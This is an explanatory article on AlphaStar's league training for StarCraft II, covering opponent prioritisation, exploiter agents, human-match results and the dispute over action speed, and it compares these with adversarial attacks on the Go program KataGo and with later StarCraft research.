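G_t = r_t + G_{t+1}, if the next action turned out at least as well as expected
G_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}), otherwise

where V is the network's estimate of the result from a position. Suppose the estimate is +0.2 before an attack and +0.5 after it. The agent then leaves its base undefended, the estimate falls to −0.4, and the match ends in a loss. The plain policy gradient scores the attack at −1 − 0.2 = −1.2 and discourages it. UPGO stops at the blunder and scores the attack at 0.5 − 0.2 = +0.3, which makes it more likely. The blunder itself still gets a negative score.

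All of this depends on good estimates, which are harder to make in StarCraft because part of the position is hidden. During training, the network that makes the estimates therefore receives both players' observations. The policy never receives the opponent's observations, and AlphaStar doesn't need the estimates when it plays people.

### Choosing opponents by win rate

The league determines which opponents each agent plays. At regular intervals, training saves a frozen copy of each agent. The copy stays in the league as an opponent but no longer learns. A central program keeps an estimate of how often each agent beats each frozen player.

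Fictitious self-play would give every frozen player the same number of matches. After a few weeks, an agent beats most of them nearly every time and learns almost nothing from another win. Prioritized fictitious self-play (PFSP) uses the win rates instead. Agent A meets the frozen player B with probability

f(P[A beats B]) / Σ_C f(P[A beats C])

where P[A beats B] is A's estimated chance of beating B, the sum covers all the candidate opponents C, and f turns a win rate into a weight. The league uses two versions of f:

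f_hard(x) = (1 − x)^p
f_var(x) = x(1 − x)

If an agent beats three opponents 90%, 50% and 20% of the time, f_hard with p = 2 gives them weights of 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, which add up to 0.90. The strongest opponent therefore gets 0.64 / 0.90, or 71% of the matches. With f_var, the weights are 0.09, 0.25 and 0.16, which add up to 0.50.

| Weighting | Agent wins 90% | Agent wins 50% | Agent wins 20% |
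|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (fictitious self-play) | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| f_hard, p = 1 | 7% | 36% | 57% |
| f_hard, p = 2 | 1% | 28% | 71% |
| f_hard, p = 4 | 0% | 13% | 87% |
| f_var | 18% | 50% | 32% |

The default is f_hard, which matches the agent most often with the opponents it finds hardest to beat. A larger p concentrates matches further on those opponents, and the agent never plays an opponent it always beats.

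This also changes which policies training favours. Suppose one policy beats nine opponents 80% of the time but beats a tenth only 10% of the time, while another beats all ten 70% of the time. Training against an equal mixture would favour the first, which has the better average, 73% against 70%. But anyone who knew about its weakness could beat it nine times in ten by playing like the tenth opponent. With f_hard, an agent using the first policy would spend most of its matches on that opponent, which would push it towards a policy like the second.

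In a two-player zero-sum game, a policy that does as well as possible against its worst-case opponent is an equilibrium policy. Prioritized fictitious self-play (PFSP) only approximates this goal, and only for opponents already in the league. *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (Yin, Yang and colleagues, 2021) calls league training heuristic, and it lacks the convergence proof that fictitious play has.

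The other weighting, f_var, is for agents that are losing badly. It weights each opponent by x(1 − x), where x is the agent's probability of beating that opponent. This is the variance of a result that is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, so it is highest when the outcome is least certain. An agent that wins 2% of its matches against one opponent, 10% against another and 40% against a third would, under f_hard with p = 2, play the first one 45% of the time and lose nearly all of those matches. Under f_var, it would play the first one 6% of the time and the third one 69% of the time. Main exploiters and struggling main agents use f_var to progress from easier opponents to harder ones.

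A simpler mixture of opponents also worked in Dota 2, a battle game between teams of five. Yin and colleagues report that OpenAI Five, OpenAI's system for the game, played 80% of its matches against itself and 20% against past versions. It chose the past versions by a score that changed with the results, and it used neither exploiters nor human data.

### Main agents and exploiters

PFSP can only choose among the opponents in the league. If every agent tries to beat everyone, none has a reason to specialise in a risky attack that works on a single opponent. DeepMind compares the solution to practising with friends, where a friend who tries out one particular strategy to expose a flaw is more useful than one who just tries to win as many matches as possible.

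The league therefore has three types of agent. They differ in which opponents they play, when a frozen copy of them is saved, and whether they are then reset to the weights learned from human games.

| | Main agents | Main exploiters | League exploiters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | One per race | One per race | Two per race |
| Opponents | One another and all past players | The main agents | All past players |
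| Frozen copy joins the league | Every 2 billion steps | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of matches, or after 4 billion steps | After beating every player in the league in over 70% of matches, or after 2 billion steps |
| Return to human-trained weights | Never | After every copy | After a copy, with 25% probability |

**Main agents** spend 35% of their matches on self-play, in which the latest main agents of the three races play each other. This gives them the fast progress of ordinary self-play. Another 50% are PFSP matches against all the frozen players. The last 15% are against past main exploiters and "forgotten" players, which are older main agents that the current one can no longer beat. If there are none, these matches become self-play too.

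The AlphaStar paper does not specify how to decide that a player is forgotten. DI-engine's *Source code for ding.league.starcraft_player*, an open-source reimplementation, checks the past exploiters first. If the agent's win rate against any of them is below a threshold (0.3, according to a comment in the code), the program chooses a past exploiter as the opponent, using f_hard with p = 2. Otherwise it looks for past main agents that the current one does not beat reliably, and uses self-play if it finds none.

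Main agents never return to their starting weights, so they accumulate what they learn throughout training. Their opponents come from the entire league, and they have to beat all of them. *An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios* (2023), which applied league training to simulated football, compares this with Policy-Space Response Oracles, where each new policy trains against only a subset of players, chosen using game theory.

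**Main exploiters** train only to find weaknesses in the current main agents. A new exploiter has only human-level skills and may lose almost every match at first. While its chance of winning is below 20%, it plays half its matches against older copies of the main agents, using f_var to pick ones it can compete with. As it improves, it faces more recent copies and finally the current agents.

After a copy of a main exploiter joins the league, the exploiter restarts from the network trained on human games. If it kept its weights, it would probably go on refining the attack it had already found. Restarting gives it access to the full range of human openings, so its next attack may be different.

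**League exploiters** look for blind spots that all the players share. For example, if no player in the league prepares for invisible units, an agent that builds Dark Templars can beat them all. A prepared opponent may easily stop such a strategy, but league exploiters can survive with it because main exploiters don't attack them. A league exploiter has a 25% chance of being reset after each copy it adds to the league, so it contributes four copies on average before it starts again. This gives it longer to develop a strategy than a main exploiter has.

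These rules only work if an exploiter can catch up with a main agent that never stops training. *TStarBot-X* notes that AlphaStar's exploiters started from the human-trained network and caught up within a single training period. When the TStarBot-X team rebuilt the league with less computing power, the same amount of training would have taken more than 10 days per period. Shorter periods left exploiters hardly able to catch up with the main agent, and the problem got worse as training went on.

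### How the league repairs a weakness

The closest thing to a recorded case comes from the earlier league that trained the December 2018 version of AlphaStar. Its agents had no fixed roles, but each had its own objective, such as beating one particular competitor or building more of a certain unit. According to DeepMind, agents at first favoured risky early attacks with Photon Cannons, defensive towers that a player can build secretly in the enemy's base. These attacks disappeared during training as other agents learned to defeat them.

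This invented example shows how the same attack would pass through the later league. Suppose the Protoss main agent has stopped checking the area around its base in the first few minutes of each game because none of its recent opponents built anything there.

1. A main exploiter starts from the human-trained network, which sometimes opens with cannons because some people do. The attack wins more often than anything else it tries, so reinforcement learning makes the attack more common and improves its timing. The exploiter soon beats the Protoss main agent 90% of the time.
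2. If the attack also beats the Terran and Zerg main agents in over 70% of matches, a frozen copy joins the league at once. Otherwise it joins when the exploiter reaches its limit of 4 billion steps. The exploiter goes back to the human-trained weights, but the frozen copy keeps the attack.
3. The Protoss main agent now meets the frozen copy through PFSP. Suppose the league has 100 frozen players, and the main agent beats the other 99 of them 95% of the time. An equal mixture would give the cannon player 1% of the matches. With f_hard and p = 2, it gets 77%.
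4. The main agent loses most of these matches, but it still sends out a worker to look around now and then, as human players do. It does better in those matches, so scouting and early defence become more common.

As the main agent improves, the cannon player takes up less of its time.

| Main agent's win rate against the cannon player | Cannon player's share of PFSP matches |
|---|---|
| 10% | 77% |
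| 30% | 66% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 14% |
| 95% | 1% |

PFSP makes up half of a main agent's matches, so the cannon player at first appears in about 38% of the agent's total, and the 15% reserved for past exploiters can add more. These leave fewer matches for practice against other opponents. If the main agent's defence against a different strategy weakens as a result, its win rate against that opponent falls, and PFSP selects that opponent more often too.

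The frozen copy stays in the league for the rest of training. If the main agent stops scouting again three weeks later, its win rate against the frozen copy will drop and their matches will resume. But the frozen copy no longer learns, so the main agent might learn to stop only this version of the attack, with cannons in exactly the same place. A later exploiter could then win with a slightly different version, and the process would repeat. Training exposes such a gap only if an exploiter happens to try the right variation.

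### The scale of training

The final league trained 12 agents over 44 days. Each agent had its own set of machines, which Vinyals and colleagues describe in detail.

| | For each agent | For all 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Matches in progress at once | 16,000 | 192,000 |
| Google's AI processors (third-generation TPUs) | 32 | 384 |
| Ordinary processor cores that ran the game | about 4,200 | about 50,000 |

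Each agent's learning machines processed about 50,000 steps a second, where a step is one observation and one action. At that rate, a main agent took about 11 hours to complete the 2 billion steps between frozen copies. Each step covered about 0.37 seconds of game time, so 2 billion steps amounted to more than 20 years of play.

By the end of its 44 days, the league had produced almost 900 frozen players. At the same rate, it would have produced about 1,000 if every exploiter had run to its step limit, and more if some had succeeded early. The actual total suggests that exploiters seldom reached the 70% mark early and that most joined the league because they hit the step limit. Many of the "exploits" in the league were probably strategies that gave the main agents trouble without reliably beating all three.

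## How strong and how robust the league's players were

AlphaStar first played professionals in December 2018, using agents from an earlier league that had trained for 14 days. It beat two Team Liquid players, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, 5–0 each. In 2019, agents from the later league, which included main agents and exploiters, played in a larger test against ordinary users of Blizzard's online ladder. Both tests measured how often AlphaStar won, which is weaker evidence of how it would do against an opponent looking for its weaknesses. Better evidence on that comes from Go.

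### The December 2018 matches

All ten matches were Protoss against Protoss on a single map. MaNa was among the ten strongest Protoss players in the world, according to DeepMind, but TLO was a Zerg professional playing his second race. For each match, DeepMind drew a new agent from the league's equilibrium mixture, so a weakness that MaNa spotted in one opponent might not exist in the next.

AlphaStar also received the details of every visible unit on the map at once, while its human opponents saw one screen's worth and had to move the camera to look elsewhere. The limits on how fast it could act were looser than those DeepMind later adopted.

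In January 2019 MaNa played a live match against a prototype agent that had to move a camera and had trained for only seven days. This time he won. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, attributes the win to harassment tactics, which the agent responded to by handling its units badly. He considers three explanations for the loss, namely that the camera made the game harder, that the agent needed more training, or that all the agents had such flaws and MaNa needed six matches to find one. He leans towards the first two. The agents that beat TLO had trained for about as long as the prototype, and they lost 94% of their training matches against the agents that later beat MaNa. But he could not rule out the third explanation, because nobody outside DeepMind knew whether any agent in the league had tried those tactics.

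### The dispute over speed and the camera

DeepMind argued that AlphaStar had won through better decisions. The agent averaged about 280 actions a minute, against 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and reacted in 350 milliseconds on average. Five days after the announcement, DeepMind clarified that TLO's keyboard settings had inflated his figure and that AlphaStar's bursts of useful actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

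Short bursts of fast play matter more than the average rates. Korzekwa went through the recordings and found that in the second match MaNa's peak rate over five seconds was 615 actions a minute, compared with AlphaStar's 495. MaNa reached his peak early, by switching back and forth between his workers and his main building without giving them new orders, while AlphaStar reached its peak in the battle that probably decided the match.

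Korzekwa then looked at 15 matches between professionals. In fights, the players usually peaked at 200 to 350 actions a minute, and he found no clear case above 450. AlphaStar averaged more than 400 over five seconds of fighting on 14 occasions, and more than 500 on six, with perfect accuracy and no wasted clicks. Korzekwa concludes that it probably won through speed. His evidence is limited because he judged by eye which actions belonged to a fight, and he does not claim to be an expert player.

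DeepMind's new agent with a camera almost matched one without, and both rated above 7,000 on the company's internal scale, well above the two professionals. But MaNa beat a camera prototype the first time he played one, so a high rating among agents did not guarantee a win against a person.

For the 2019 test, DeepMind gave AlphaStar a camera and capped it at 22 actions, including camera movements, in any five seconds. That is 264 actions a minute, but the game can count one AlphaStar action as three, so the cap allows up to 792 on the scale that players use. AlphaStar's peak action rates were lower than those of human players. The table gives effective actions per minute, as counted by the game, for AlphaStar and for human players on the ladder.

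| Race | AlphaStar, average | Humans, average | AlphaStar, maximum | Humans, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terran | 183 | 174 | 571 | 873 |
| Protoss | 187 | 165 | 587 | 1,814 |
| Zerg | 211 | 205 | 823 | 4,166 |

Human players' peak action rates overstate how fast they can act in a fight. For example, Korzekwa notes that Serral, then the top player, reached 600 actions a minute partly by holding down one key to produce a batch of units.

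TLO advised DeepMind on the new limits. In a statement in the AlphaStar paper, he called AlphaStar's control excellent but said that "it doesn't feel superhuman", and that it no longer caught everything when he attacked in several places. He is also an author of the paper, so his approval is not independent. AlphaStar could still target places outside its camera view more accurately than a person can, though it was less accurate than a person inside the view.

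Vinyals and colleagues also tested how much speed helped in training. In a simplified version of the league, halving the speed cap hardly changed the main agent's Elo rating (1,536 against 1,540), while doubling the cap lowered the rating to 1,411 and removing it lowered the rating to 1,392. They suggest that faster agents spent their training perfecting fights and learned fewer strategies. The 2019 agents therefore probably didn't need all the speed the cap allowed. The experiment doesn't settle how much speed helped in 2018, because its opponents were other programs, and a burst of 500 precise actions a minute may be worth much more against a person.

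Canaan (2019) doubts that any game can offer a fair comparison, because AI systems differ too much from people and from one another. Vinyals and colleagues accept that real-time matches have no agreed standard of fairness, so they consulted professional players and Blizzard.

### The anonymous ladder test

Blizzard's ladder matches players of similar skill and updates their ratings after each match. AlphaStar played on the European server under anonymous accounts, against people who had agreed to take part but did not know when they were facing it. It played on four of the seven maps then in use, because Blizzard had changed the selection shortly before the test and DeepMind did not retrain it.

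DeepMind tested its agents at three stages of training. Before any league training, the imitation networks had an average rating of 3,699, above 84% of players. After 27 days in the league, the agents were in the top 0.5% of players. After 44 days, the final agents played 30 matches for each race.

| AlphaStar's race | Rating | Ranked players below it | Wins | Against Protoss | Against Terran | Against Zerg |
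|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 6,275 | 99.93% | 25 of 30 | 11 of 14 | 4 of 4 | 10 of 12 |
| Terran | 6,048 | 99.86% | 18 of 30 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 7 | 10 of 15 |
| Zerg | 5,835 | 99.76% | 18 of 30 | 8 of 14 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 6 |

The headline figure of 99.8% is the Zerg agent's result, rounded, and is the lowest of the three. The server had about 90,000 ranked players, so roughly 60 were rated above the Protoss agent and 220 above the Zerg agent. The Terran and Zerg agents won equally often, but the Terran agent has the higher rating because it faced stronger opponents.

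The ratings rest on a formula from Blizzard, in which a player with rating r beats an opponent with rating s with probability

Φ((r − s) / 568)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. To check their calculation, the team applied it to TLO's last 200 matches and got 6,334, against the 6,336 that Blizzard reported. At those ratings TLO would beat the Protoss agent 54% of the time and the Zerg agent 81% of the time. The same formula implies a standard error of about 130 to 155 points for a rating based on 30 matches. AlphaStar's place among the top few hundred players is therefore fairly secure, but the gap between its Protoss and Terran ratings could be luck.

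Unlike programs for chess and Go, AlphaStar had not become the best player in the world. "StarCraft is nowhere near being 'solved'," David Churchill, the competition organiser, said in Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*. AlphaStar may sometimes have been able to beat the very best players. Forum posts by necrosexy and sneakyfox (2019), which link to TLO's tweets, report that it led Serral 4–1 in matches between Zerg players that November. Five informal matches are too few to show that it was the best player.

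### What each part of the training contributed

To find out which parts of the method mattered, Vinyals and colleagues ran ablations, experiments that remove one part at a time. They could not repeat the full 44 days of training, so the ablations used only Protoss against Protoss on one map and stopped after 10 billion steps. If that limit applied to each agent, it is about a twentieth of the steps an agent processed in the full league.

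Each rating of the resulting agents came from 11,000 matches against a fixed set of test opponents. The set included the first 20 main agents and the first 20 league exploiters that the full league produced for Protoss, and agents that followed 17 hand-picked strategies, such as an early cannon attack.

The comparison of leagues began with main agents alone and added one type of exploiter at a time.

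| League | Main agent's Elo | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

Relative population performance compares whole populations. Suppose that P_ij is the chance that player i of league A beats player j of league B. Each league chooses the mixture of its own players that does best against the other league's best mixture, which is a Nash equilibrium between the two. If league A picks player i with probability p_i, and league B picks player j with probability q_j, then A's score is

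Σ_i Σ_j p_i P_ij q_j

An average win rate can hide the fact that one league is stronger than another. Suppose league A has three players, who always play rock, paper and scissors respectively, and league B has only the rock and paper players. If everyone in A plays everyone in B and a draw counts as half a win, A scores 50%. If each league instead uses its best mixture of players, A sends paper two thirds of the time and scissors one third, B sends rock one third of the time and paper two thirds, and A scores 67%. A is stronger because B has no player that beats paper.

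A high score therefore means that a league can exploit gaps in another league without leaving many of its own. The scores depend on the league used for comparison, so their order means more than their exact size. Exploiters made a very large difference on this measure and a smaller one in Elo. Some of the last gain in Elo may reflect practice for the test, because the test opponents included league exploiters.

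The second experiment used only main agents and compared ways of choosing their opponents. The last column shows each agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training, as a rough measure of forgetting.

| Choice of opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious self-play | 1,143 | 69% |
| Prioritized fictitious self-play (PFSP) | 1,273 | 70% |
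| Pure self-play | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half PFSP, half self-play | 1,540 | 71% |

Pure self-play raised Elo almost as fast as the mixed scheme, but its agent typically lost more than half its games against some older version, a weakness that the ratings alone didn't show. Agents trained with fictitious self-play still played well against old opponents but improved slowly. The mixed scheme combined fast improvement with robustness against old opponents.

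Human data mattered even more than exploiters did. In this table each of the last three rows adds something to the row above it.

| Use of human data | Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, with no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from the imitation network | 1,020 |
| With a penalty for moving away from human play | 1,400 |
| With the strategy statistic z | 1,540 |

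Without human data, the agent rated 149, below the game's "very easy" built-in opponent at 418. Learning was slow in that setting, and a longer run might have done better. Starting from the imitation network and then training freely gained only 84 points over imitation alone. The penalty added another 380.

In the full league, newer main agents consistently beat older ones, so they seemed to avoid cycles. Among the Protoss players, the team counted about 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles that included at least one exploiter, but only about 200 made up entirely of main agents.

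### What the ladder test left out

Vinyals and colleagues designed the ladder test to measure AlphaStar's strength against opponents who did not know who they were playing. They note that the test does not directly measure how far people could exploit AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly.

An agent's ladder rating can hide a serious weakness if few opponents know about it. If one opponent in 50 uses an attack the agent can't beat, a 65% win rate drops only to 63.7%.

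Players tried to study AlphaStar. Scientific American reports that after about 50 matches, some of them noticed three accounts that had played the same number of matches over the same period. DeepMind then stopped that stage of the test early, and in the final stage spread the matches over several accounts. This protected the accuracy of the ratings but also prevented opponents from preparing for AlphaStar.

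Korzekwa watched recordings of games from that summer in which players believed they had faced AlphaStar. The suspected agent sometimes walled itself into its base, crowded its units into a dangerous narrow passage to reach one enemy, or stuck with a failing plan. After the final test, MaNa said in comments published by DeepMind that he could still spot weaknesses. Churchill thought AlphaStar was vulnerable to strategies it had not seen before.

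The team's own evidence suggested that the main agents became more robust during training. Over the 44 days, they beat a growing share of 17 hand-chosen strategies from outside the league. The main exploiters also did worse as training went on, which the team takes as a sign that the main agents had become harder to exploit. That is plausible, but later exploiters also had to improve more after each restart to catch up with the main agents, and had no more training steps to do it in. The 17 strategies also did not adapt to AlphaStar's play the way a determined opponent would.

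### Attacking a superhuman Go program

Outsiders have been able to attack a finished Go program for as long as they liked. In Go, players take turns placing black and white stones on a board and capture a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by self-play. Before each move it searches possible continuations, and anyone can raise the number of search steps, called visits.

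Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs solely to beat KataGo. The attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's moves. It had no access to the network's weights and no special moves. It started from random weights and played first against early, weak versions of KataGo, then stronger ones, then ones with more search.

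The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. It left scattered stones in KataGo's territory and tricked KataGo into passing. The game ends when both players pass, and under the computer rules that KataGo used, KataGo lost the territory because the stones were still there. When the team barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result, the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

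Repeating the training against this protected version produced a different attack. The new attacker lets KataGo build a large group of stones in a ring, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning usually stays above 99% until shortly before the capture, sometimes until the move before. Training the attacker took about 14% as much compute as training KataGo.

| KataGo's search per move | Games won by the ring attack |
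|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 97% |
| 1 million visits | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 72% |

All four rows are for KataGo without the passing rule. More search helped it, but not enough. The team estimates that KataGo is already much stronger than any human at 4,096 visits, and at 10 million visits it needs over an hour for each move on a good home computer.

The attackers play Go so badly that amateurs beat them, yet they beat KataGo, which beats professionals. Wang and colleagues point out that, given the spinning-top picture, we would not expect such a cycle at KataGo's level of skill.

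One member of the team, a strong Go player, learned the ring attack from the game records. Playing without computer help, he won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. He even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage. People, including many strong players, had used KataGo for years without finding this weakness, so ordinary play was a poor way to discover it.

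### Three defences that failed

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with a ring attack under way. The old attacker soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained it further against the new KataGo, and it won 47% of its games at 4,096 visits using a slightly different ring.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence again after KataGo had trained for longer, and tried two others. The first was nine rounds of attack and defence. In each round, KataGo trained until it could beat the latest attacker, playing 18% of its games against that attacker and the rest against itself. The attacker then trained against the improved KataGo. The second defence was a new program that used a vision transformer, a type of neural network that can relate distant points directly. KataGo's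 network builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, which might explain why it misjudges large rings.

| Defence | New attacker | Defender's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 | Ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
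| Nine rounds | Ninth attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Attacker trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | Attacker trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then can't recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. Most of the other successful attacks were versions of the ring attack, with differences that a person would find trivial.

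The defences made KataGo harder to beat. After nine rounds it could defeat all eight earlier attackers, and the separately trained attacker won only 4% of games when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits. Although KataGo learned to stop particular rings, it did not learn to recognise rings in general, as people quickly do. Since the vision transformer failed too, Tseng and colleagues think self-play is the likely cause. A program that only plays itself is unlikely to explore positions it already misjudges.

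### What this implies for leagues with exploiters

KataGo trained without exploiters, so its weakness does not show that AlphaStar had a similar one. An exploiter might have found the ring attack early in training, when the weakness was easy to correct. Both Go teams suggest that populations such as AlphaStar's league may be more robust than self-play, but neither tested one.

The nine rounds of attack and defence are the closest comparison, since they resemble a league with one main agent and one main exploiter. However, each attacker started from the previous attacker's weights, and all nine used some kind of ring. AlphaStar's main exploiters restarted from the human-trained network instead, which should produce more varied attacks, and its league also had league exploiters.

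Restarting limits how much an exploiter can learn, though. A main exploiter had at most 4 billion steps before its reset, about 2% of the steps a main agent took over the 44 days. The ring attack used 14% as much processor time as KataGo's training, the gift attack 6%, and the separately trained attacker just under 5%. Steps in StarCraft and processor time in Go aren't directly comparable, but an exploiter's failure within 2% is weak evidence that a longer attack would fail.

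Finding attacks also takes more computing power than defending against them. In the nine rounds, the attackers used 18 times as much computing power as the defender. Nine of AlphaStar's 12 agents were exploiters, which gave them three times the computing power of the main agents. Tseng and colleagues therefore recommend less compute-intensive ways to generate many different attacks, along with population methods and defences that keep learning while an attacker probes them. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which uses less computing power because it searches directly for situations in which an agent fails, without training an attacker.

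## StarCraft research since AlphaStar

Groups that rebuilt AlphaStar's league with less computing power found that its exploiters stopped finding weaknesses in other agents, so the groups trained them differently. More recently, researchers have had language models play StarCraft II. The models can beat the game's built-in opponents but often take 10 seconds or more to make a decision.

### Rebuilding the league on a smaller budget

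Tencent's *TStarBot-X* first copied AlphaStar's league for one race, Zerg, on one map. The copy had one main agent and four exploiters, and it generated match data at about 1/73 of AlphaStar's rate. The main agent kept improving, but within days it settled on an early attack with either Zerglings or Roaches. The rest of the league used few other units.

The match-up may be part of the reason. The team counted the units in AlphaStar's own matches against people and found that the Zerg agent had built the same four types in every match against another Zerg player.

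To get more variety, the team trained six specialised versions of its human-trained network, each on matches with a particular unit or strategy, such as an attack with workers. Six of the eight exploiters in the new league started from these versions. Instead of always returning to its starting weights, an exploiter also continued, where possible, from a past exploiter that still beat the main agent in 20% to 50% of matches, so it had less catching up to do.

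The team also wrote six rules for the main agent, such as preparing air defences after seeing an air unit, and training pushed its policy towards these rules in the relevant situations. For the last 15 days, the team also penalised the agent for moving away from its own policy of about 12 hours earlier. AlphaStar's penalty for moving away from human play was less useful here because TStarBot-X's network trained on human games was weak. In week-long comparisons, the specialised exploiters made the main agent clearly stronger, the rules added a little more strength, and the new penalty added a lot.

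After weeks of training, the main agent won all 24 matches against two players ranked Master and 11 of 12 against two Grandmasters, the rank above. Both Masters played Zerg, which was not their usual race, and the agent did not have to move a camera. The Grandmaster who won a match said the agent was bad at multitasking.

### Giving exploiters a target

In *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023) found that the exploiters in their copy of AlphaStar's league gradually lost the ability to beat the main agent. They suspected that an exploiter searching freely could no longer find a weakness in such a strong opponent. Their system, ROA-Star, therefore gives 80% of exploiters a strategy to aim for. Each of these exploiters receives a z, AlphaStar's summary of the build order and units in a human match, and keeps it until its next reset.

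Some exploiters start from the main agent's current weights and practise one of the strategies it wins with most often, looking for mistakes in how the main agent handles its units. Others start from the human-trained network and practise strategies that the main agent carries out badly.

ROA-Star changed AlphaStar's reward for following a build order to help agents learn rare strategies. AlphaStar's reward uses edit distance, so an agent gets almost the full reward even if it omits the one building the strategy depends on. ROA-Star's reward counts correct items only up to the first mistake. On six neglected strategies, exploiters that had completed the rest of the build order got the last item right 50% to 80% of the time with ROA-Star's reward, compared with 0% with AlphaStar's.

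ROA-Star also tries to work out what the opponent is doing. A separate network, trained on human matches, predicts the opponent's hidden units, buildings and research from what the agent has seen. The agent receives this network's summary of the opponent's strategy and earns a reward for scouting that improves the prediction:

scouting reward = max(H(now) − lowest H in the next 30 seconds, 0)

H is the cross-entropy, which is high when the network gives the truth a low probability. Suppose the opponent has secretly built a Stargate, which produces air units, and the network gives this a probability of 20%. H for that item is −ln 0.2 = 1.61. If a scout finds the Stargate and the probability rises to 90%, H falls to 0.11 and the agent earns a reward of 1.50.

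With opponent modelling, the win rate rose from 22% to 52% against one strategy based on Stalkers, a ranged ground unit, and by 6 to 10 percentage points against three other strategies.

Huang and colleagues then trained the full system and their copy of AlphaStar for 10 days each and tested both main agents against every player from the two leagues.

| | Copy of AlphaStar | ROA-Star |
|---|---|---|
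| Average win rate | 70% | 84% |
| Lowest win rate against any player | 1% | 44% |
| Relative population performance | 22% | 78% |

The 1% figure comes from a short run of the copy on a smaller budget, so the original AlphaStar may have been more robust. But Huang and colleagues also report that Grandmasters on the ladder easily beat AlphaStar with uncommon strategies such as an early cannon attack, and that AlphaStar seldom scouted effectively.

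Unlike the AlphaStar ladder test, the ROA-Star test had three professionals each play the agent 20 times, in two sessions a week apart, and let them study recordings of their matches during breaks. ROA-Star won 12–8 against one and drew 10–10 with the other two. It started ahead of all three, so the two who drew must have won most of their later matches. None found a strategy that beat it every time. A fourth player, herO, then ranked second in the world among Protoss players, lost one best-of-three match 2–0 and won another 2–1.

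The paper calls ROA-Star superhuman, but 35 wins and 30 losses in matches limited to one race and one map are weak evidence for that. It also claims that ROA-Star used orders of magnitude fewer resources than AlphaStar. The main agent trained on 44 billion steps, about three quarters fewer than AlphaStar's 190 billion.

### Borrowing the opponent's judgement

Another way to speed up an exploiter is to tell it how well it is doing before the match ends. Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Exploiter*, take this information from the frozen main agent it is trying to beat. After each move, the exploiter receives

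r − α γ max_a Q(s′, a)

where r is the game's own reward, s′ is the position the main agent now faces, and Q is the main agent's estimate of its result for each action a. The discount γ is close to 1, and α sets how much the estimate counts. With α = 0.1, a move that leaves the main agent expecting +0.8 costs the exploiter about 0.08, and one that leaves it expecting −0.5 earns about 0.05. In practice, a constant shifts the extra term so that it is never positive, because an exploiter might otherwise collect reward by prolonging a good position instead of winning.

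Bairamian and colleagues ran their largest experiment on duels in For Honor, a sword-fighting game, and did not test this on StarCraft. In each of three runs, their exploiter reached an 85% win rate against the current main agent 11 times within 24 hours. Exploiters with hand-designed rewards for hitting or avoiding hits did so 9 times in their best runs, and ordinary exploiters did so less often. Main agents trained against the new exploiters won 80% of duels against those from the ordinary league. In a simpler boxing game, though, a plain reward for each punch landed worked better.

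The method depends on the main agent detecting when its position is bad. KataGo usually did not detect the ring attack until just before the capture, so a reward based on its estimates would have discouraged the attack. The small values of α in these experiments limit this effect, but the method should work best on weaknesses that the main agent can already detect.

### How a language model plays StarCraft

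League training still takes many processors running for weeks. A language model has already learned something about strategy from text, but it needs software that describes the match to it and carries out the commands in its replies.

*SC2Arena and StarEvolve* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of such a description. Four minutes into a sample match, the text gives the player's race, 175 minerals and 154 units of gas. It then lists each unit with a number, coordinates, health and current task. The model replies with an action, a target and the numbers of the units that should perform the action. Language models are poor at working out from coordinates which objects are close together, so the software lists each unit after its nearest neighbour. It also combines the mining workers into a single entry.

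TextStarCraft II, a test environment from 2024, asks for less. The model chooses high-level commands, and scripts handle the details of carrying them out.

The delay is harder to fix. Ahn, Kim and Choi (2025), in *Society of Mind Meets Real-Time Strategy*, measured 12 seconds per request for TextStarCraft II's original agent, or about 270 game steps. The agent made 636 requests in a 20-minute match, or more than two hours of waiting. *Orak* (2025), a benchmark that covers many video games, pauses StarCraft II while the model responds, so it tests planning without the time pressure that human players face.

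The environments also differ in how much of the game they include. The first, second and fourth rows follow Shen and colleagues' comparison, and the third describes the environment Ahn and colleagues built.

| Environment | Detailed control of units | All three races | Agents can play each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-PySC2 | Yes | No | No |
| TextStarCraft II | No | No | No |
| TextSCII-All | No | Yes | Yes |
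| SC2Arena | Yes | Yes | Yes |

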